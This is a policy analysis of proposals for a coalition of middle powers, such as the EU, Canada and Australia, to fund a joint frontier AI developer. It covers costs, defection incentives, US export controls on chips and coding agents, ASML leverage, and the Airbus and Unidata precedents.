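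The blueprint has no total budget. It projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the hardware for the most expensive chip cluster will cost $20.6 billion. But a training run is only part of a programme's cost. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI or MiniMax, a $6.6 billion run would imply spending $29 billion to $69 billion a year.

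Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers home. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies long ago, so it is a count of people the project could try to recruit.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's policy website that the OECD doesn't endorse, makes the same case more briefly. It puts more weight on reliability, arguing that members may gain more from trustworthy models than from matching the leaders on every test.

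Other proposals, modeled on CERN, would use a treaty to set up a joint laboratory that members fund according to national income. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a report that the European Commission, inspired by CERN, was considering spending up to €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. But Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading because frontier AI, unlike particle physics, has many military uses.

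Belfield prefers a project modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States would lead, and allies in Europe and Asia would share the cost with companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. The data centres would be in the United States, whose government would consult the allies but make the final decisions. Members would use the model through an API, or licensed organisations in each country would receive its weights. The partners would start with a pilot and spend more only if it worked.

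The export-control order of June 2026 makes the API version much less attractive, since the United States could switch it off. The allies' money is also less attractive than Belfield expected. He thought the cost might exceed what companies could raise, but Anthropic alone has since committed to spend about $895 billion.

Leicht proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, without the United States. It would set up a developer that operates like a private company, with governments as the main shareholders. He compares this to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Each member would appoint a senior politician to handle relations with the company. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights.

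| Proposal | Members | Budget | Legal form | Who holds the weights | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure, no total | Partnership with a few core sites | Founders decide | At or near the frontier |
| CERN-style laboratory | Mainly European states | Up to €100 billion in the 2024 idea | Treaty organisation | Depends on the treaty | Research, perhaps including frontier models |
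| Belfield | United States and allies | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Public–private partnership | The project, and possibly licensed organisations | Frontier |
| Leicht | EU, Canada, Australia | About $500 billion over four years | Company owned mainly by governments | Not specified, presumably the company | Frontier |

### What Leicht's coalition would pay

Leicht's budget averages $125 billion a year. The EU, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, so the project would cost them about 0.5% of their GDP. If they paid in proportion to GDP, the EU would pay about $105 billion a year, Canada $11.5 billion and Australia $9 billion. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would lower the cost to about 0.35% of combined GDP.

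Rich countries can afford this. Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, which it plans to spend over 12 years. The EU itself would find it harder, because its budget is only about 1% of its members' income. Most of the money would have to come from national treasuries, so Leicht's three members would in practice be 29 governments, each with its own parliament.

### A member leaves for an American deal

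Leicht expects the United States to try to break up the coalition by offering individual members incentives such as data centre investment or an exemption from export controls. These offers would tempt some governments. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes aligning with one superpower in return for guaranteed access as the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they depend on American security guarantees.

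To discourage governments from leaving, he proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and that any government that leaves early lose its shares.

The threat of losing its shares is least likely to keep a government in the project early on, when most of its contribution is still unpaid. Suppose Canada owns 9% of the developer and has paid $11.5 billion after one year, with $34.5 billion still to pay. If the developer has a 30% chance of being worth $1 trillion and is otherwise worthless, Canada's stake is worth $27 billion on average. Leaving would save $34.5 billion, so even without an American offer, Canada would do better to leave unless it valued access to the model at more than $7.5 billion. After three years, Canada would have only $11.5 billion left to pay, and the same stake would be a good reason to stay.

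Paying everything into a joint fund at the start would solve this problem, because leaving would no longer save any money. But governments would have to borrow about $500 billion before the project had produced anything. The fund also couldn't secure everything the project needs, because engineers can resign and a data centre in Australia remains subject to Australian law even if the coalition owns it.

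With so many governments, at least one will probably leave. If each of the 29 had a 2% chance of leaving in any year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all of them staying for four years would be about 10%. The project therefore needs to survive departures. It could manage without Canada if the others paid 10% more. Losing Germany, which has about a fifth of the combined GDP, would raise the others' payments by about a quarter.

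### The United States withholds chips

The project would need about 3 million chips, nearly all of them from Nvidia, and the US government could block their export. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which wants more customers, would lobby against a ban.

If that failed, the coalition would threaten to withhold things that American AI companies need. Its strongest leverage is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Leicht also mentions raw materials, and memory chips if East Asian countries join.

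The threat would be hard to carry out without hurting the project. Most of ASML's best machines go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and TSMC's factories make the chips the coalition wants to buy. Stopping deliveries would also work slowly, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. Refusing to service those machines would do damage sooner, but it would also reduce the coalition's own chip supply. The United States could retaliate by withholding American parts, including the light source, which ASML's subsidiary in San Diego develops.

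A threat can deter even if carrying it out would hurt both sides. Leicht argues that the United States would rather tolerate a project it expects to fail than risk its own chip supply. That is plausible early on, but the deterrent would weaken as the project became a serious competitor.

Buying chips early would reduce the risk, since installed chips keep running after a ban, but the coalition would need data centres to put them in. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, and two to three years in most of the ten countries studied. Leicht thinks the project might have a frontier model within two years of its launch. If these estimates are right, it would have to train that model mostly on rented or existing computers, and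 American companies own much of the computing capacity available to rent.

### The United States withholds coding agents

Leicht expects AI agents to do much of the work at a frontier developer by 2027. The project would have no agents of its own at first, and he notes that Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. He suggests buying agents from a more willing American supplier, perhaps by offering to run them on the project's chips, until the project can build its own.

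Under Greenblatt's rough formula for research progress, the project would slow by about a third if losing foreign agents halved its effective labour, and by about 27% if it lost half its computing.

The project could use open-weight coding models as a backup. But the most capable are Chinese, and a project with such close links to national-security agencies might not trust them to write its code. Mistral's models would be easier to trust but probably less productive.

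### Members divide the work, or voters lose patience

Governments that pay billions will want laboratories and data centres at home. Abecassis and colleagues propose limiting the number of core sites, and Leicht proposes keeping governments out of technical decisions. But Leicht also expects that the company would operate in several cities and choose some data centre locations for political reasons.

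A few extra offices would do little harm, but a badly placed data centre could be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million in lifetime value. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would lose about $5.5 billion if it were put in a country that took a year longer to build it. This is only a rough guide for a research project, because the figure mostly reflects lost sales of computing. But the project would also lose a year when it has little time to compete.

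Splitting a single training run between countries can slow it down. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. The members could instead concentrate training in one or two places and spread out the data centres for inference, which each country needs anyway.

Public support could run out before the project has a good model. Most members would hold a national election during the four years, and Leicht expects AI to become less popular as people lose jobs or see it misused. His $80 billion for political compensation comes to about $150 for each of the coalition's 520 million people. That might offset higher electricity bills, but it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks frontier AI is dangerous.

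Early results would help more. In its first year, the project could adapt open-weight models for public services at a tiny fraction of its budget, which would give voters something useful to judge. But some voters might conclude that the adapted models were good enough and ask why the project needed the rest of the money.

### Using the supply chain to win access

A coalition could use its hold on chip supplies to bargain for access to American models instead of building its own. A response to Leicht by the writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes trying this first. Bargaining would need the same political alliance as building a model but almost no money, and if it failed, the members could then build a model together.

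The essay draws on a list by Judith Dada of what each country could contribute: ASML's machines from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea, chip-making equipment from Japan, energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and skilled people from Britain. Some of these would let governments exert far more pressure than others. Governments can block exports of machines and memory by refusing licences, but the United States has plenty of energy and data of its own, and British researchers are free to work for American companies. The most useful items on the list therefore depend on South Korea and Japan, two of the countries Leicht thinks are unlikely to join.

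ASML's history is the main reason for doubt. The Dutch company has been the only supplier of EUV machines for years, yet guywj concedes that this has given the Netherlands almost no bargaining power and has invited more American pressure. After the United States lobbied it, the Dutch government blocked exports of the machines to China from 2019 and later restricted some older models too. The United States could press the Netherlands in other areas, including defence, finance and trade.

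That experience is limited evidence of what a coalition could do, because the Netherlands acted alone and the dispute was about sales to China, not about threatening to cut off American companies. A coalition would be harder to intimidate, but the United States could still offer each member a separate deal, as it could if they built a joint model.

Trying leverage first also delays the project. Suppose, for illustration, that every six months of delay adds $100 billion to the price of a $500 billion project, and that bargaining has a one-in-five chance of making the project unnecessary. Bargaining would then save $100 billion on average. If it took six months, the expected cost of the delay would be $80 billion, because there is a four-in-five chance that the members would still have to build, and bargaining would be worth trying. If it took a year, the expected cost would be $160 billion,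 and it would be better to start building right away. A coalition that does not intend to build can ignore this cost.

By threatening to withhold machines, the coalition might protect the project's chip supply or win access to American models, but it would have difficulty doing both. Using the threat for one purpose would give the United States a reason to develop substitutes before the coalition could use it for the other.

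Even so, governments have good reason to develop this kind of leverage. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four futures that differ in how fast AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. Control over a critical step in the supply chain is useful in almost all of them, and most useful where progress is fast and the gap is large. A national frontier model is useful in fewer of them, because it adds little if open-weight models stay close behind.

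Governments could also bargain with offers instead of threats. An essay from the research organisation Forethought suggests that allies use America's need for their help against China to secure a share of the benefits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly want the United States in a coalition of democracies that would speed up each other's data centre projects and share safety research. Such a deal is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it leaves the models under American control.

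### Linked national laboratories

Governments that don't want to commit to a joint developer could start with separate laboratories and link them. Each laboratory would own its chips and train its own models, but share data, test results and staff with the others. If the arrangement worked, the laboratories could merge later.

Some links of this kind already exist. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres and laboratories from several countries, including the United States, work on very large models for science. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are studying federated learning. In this method, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data, and the sites then combine the changes to the weights without sharing the data.

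A merger would be easier if the laboratories used the same software, data formats and security rules from the start. The governments should also agree in advance on what would trigger a merger, such as a long loss of access to American models or an end to open-weight releases. Otherwise each government would probably find a reason to keep its own laboratory.

Linking laboratories now and merging them later is a poor route to the frontier, because the leaders' budgets can grow in the meantime. Four laboratories with $1 billion a year each could together match what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. If they merged two years later, and the leaders' budgets had kept doubling every year, they would have a quarter of what they needed. Linked laboratories make more sense for countries that want good follower models and a trained workforce, because those are useful even if the merger never happens.

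### Airbus and Unidata

Europe has tried twice to challenge a dominant American industry with a joint company. Airbus succeeded, and the computer venture Unidata collapsed within about two years.

French and West German manufacturers founded Airbus in 1970 as equal partners. Britain's government had left the project in 1969, after Rolls-Royce won a contract to supply engines for an American airliner, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. Spain joined in 1971. Britain returned in 1979 with a 20% share, which left the French and German partners with 37.9% each and Spain with 4.2%. Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974, but Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

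Economists have disagreed about whether Europe's subsidies to Airbus were worth it. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman, in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (1988), found that aircraft buyers gained from the A300 and the United States lost, while the net effect on Europe was uncertain. Damien Neven and Paul Seabright, in *European Industrial Policy* (1995), estimated that Europe probably gained overall, largely because Airbus took profits from American manufacturers. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik, in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004), found that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the United States and Europe agreed to limit subsidies in 1992. This suggests that the subsidies had made aircraft cheaper for airlines everywhere, including in countries that paid nothing.

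A joint AI model would have less scope than Airbus had to lower prices or take profit from the market leaders. Boeing had few competitors, whereas AI prices are already falling 13-fold a year and some good models are free. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so there may not yet be much profit to take. The economic case would be stronger if one or two companies dominated the market and raised prices.

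Unidata began in 1973, when Siemens of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and the French company CII agreed to build a common range of computers to compete with IBM. Each company designed some of the machines and kept its own business. In 1975 the French government decided to merge CII with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull. Honeywell kept 47% of the merged firm. Siemens and Philips then gave up on Unidata.

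| | Airbus | Unidata | Joint AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a product stays competitive | Decades | Several years | Months |
| Partners' own competing products | Few | All three made computers | Mistral's and Cohere's, unless the project buys them out |
| American supplier that gains from success | General Electric, which sold it engines | None of similar importance | Nvidia |
| Effect of a major partner leaving | Survived, because the wing-maker stayed | Collapsed | Depends on how much money and computing is already in place |

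Airbus and Unidata each lost a partner that had an American alternative. Airbus survived because it kept the part of Britain's contribution it needed, while Unidata lost a company that designed some of its main products. These cases support Leicht's idea of locking in contributions and suggest that no single country should control something the AI developer can't replace.

The A300 also used American engines, so a joint project can succeed while relying on American technology. General Electric wanted to sell engines, just as Nvidia wants to sell chips. But the US government didn't regard a European airliner as a security threat. It fought Airbus's subsidies mainly through trade negotiations and lawsuits, and didn't win the right to impose tariffs over them until 2019. By contrast, its order to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models took effect the day it was issued.

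A jointly funded AI developer would resemble Airbus because it would have the support of an American supplier and customers who want another source. It would be more like Unidata in that its products would quickly become outdated and a member could easily find an American partner. Airbus had decades to catch up with Boeing, and that is the hardest of its advantages to reproduce because AI advances so quickly.

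### What governments have agreed by late 2026

The agreements so far mostly concern shared computing, research and standards. Canada has gone furthest. On 30 October 2026 it joined EuroHPC, which buys and runs public supercomputers in Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canadian researchers and companies will be able to use Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). Jupiter's 24,000 chips are less than 1% of the number in Leicht's plan, and Canada will share them with many other users.

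Canada and the EU signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025. In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), they also agreed to explore joint research on new AI architectures and agents. That research could lead to a shared model, but agreeing to explore it doesn't commit either side to funding one.

In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Finland may join, according to Digital Watch's *Canada and Finland set out sovereign technology and AI cooperation agenda*. When Canada's AI minister visited Berlin in November, the talks focused on safety and shared standards and produced no new funding terms or deadlines (EconoTimes, *Solomon’s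 Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus*).

Larger groups of governments have agreed on less. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October, 17 countries endorsed a common agenda for using AI in government science, covering data, computing and research integrity (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*).

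The EU's computing plans are running late. Abecassis and colleagues counted on Europe having five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction had not begun on any by June 2026, more than a year after the Commission announced the programme.

Many possible members of a coalition have joined a US-led one, Pax Silica, which cooperates on supply chains for AI and chips. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after France dropped its initial objections. That was within weeks of the order that cut EU citizens off from Anthropic's newest models. Membership makes a threat to withhold ASML's machines from the United States harder to believe, though European governments can still build a model together.
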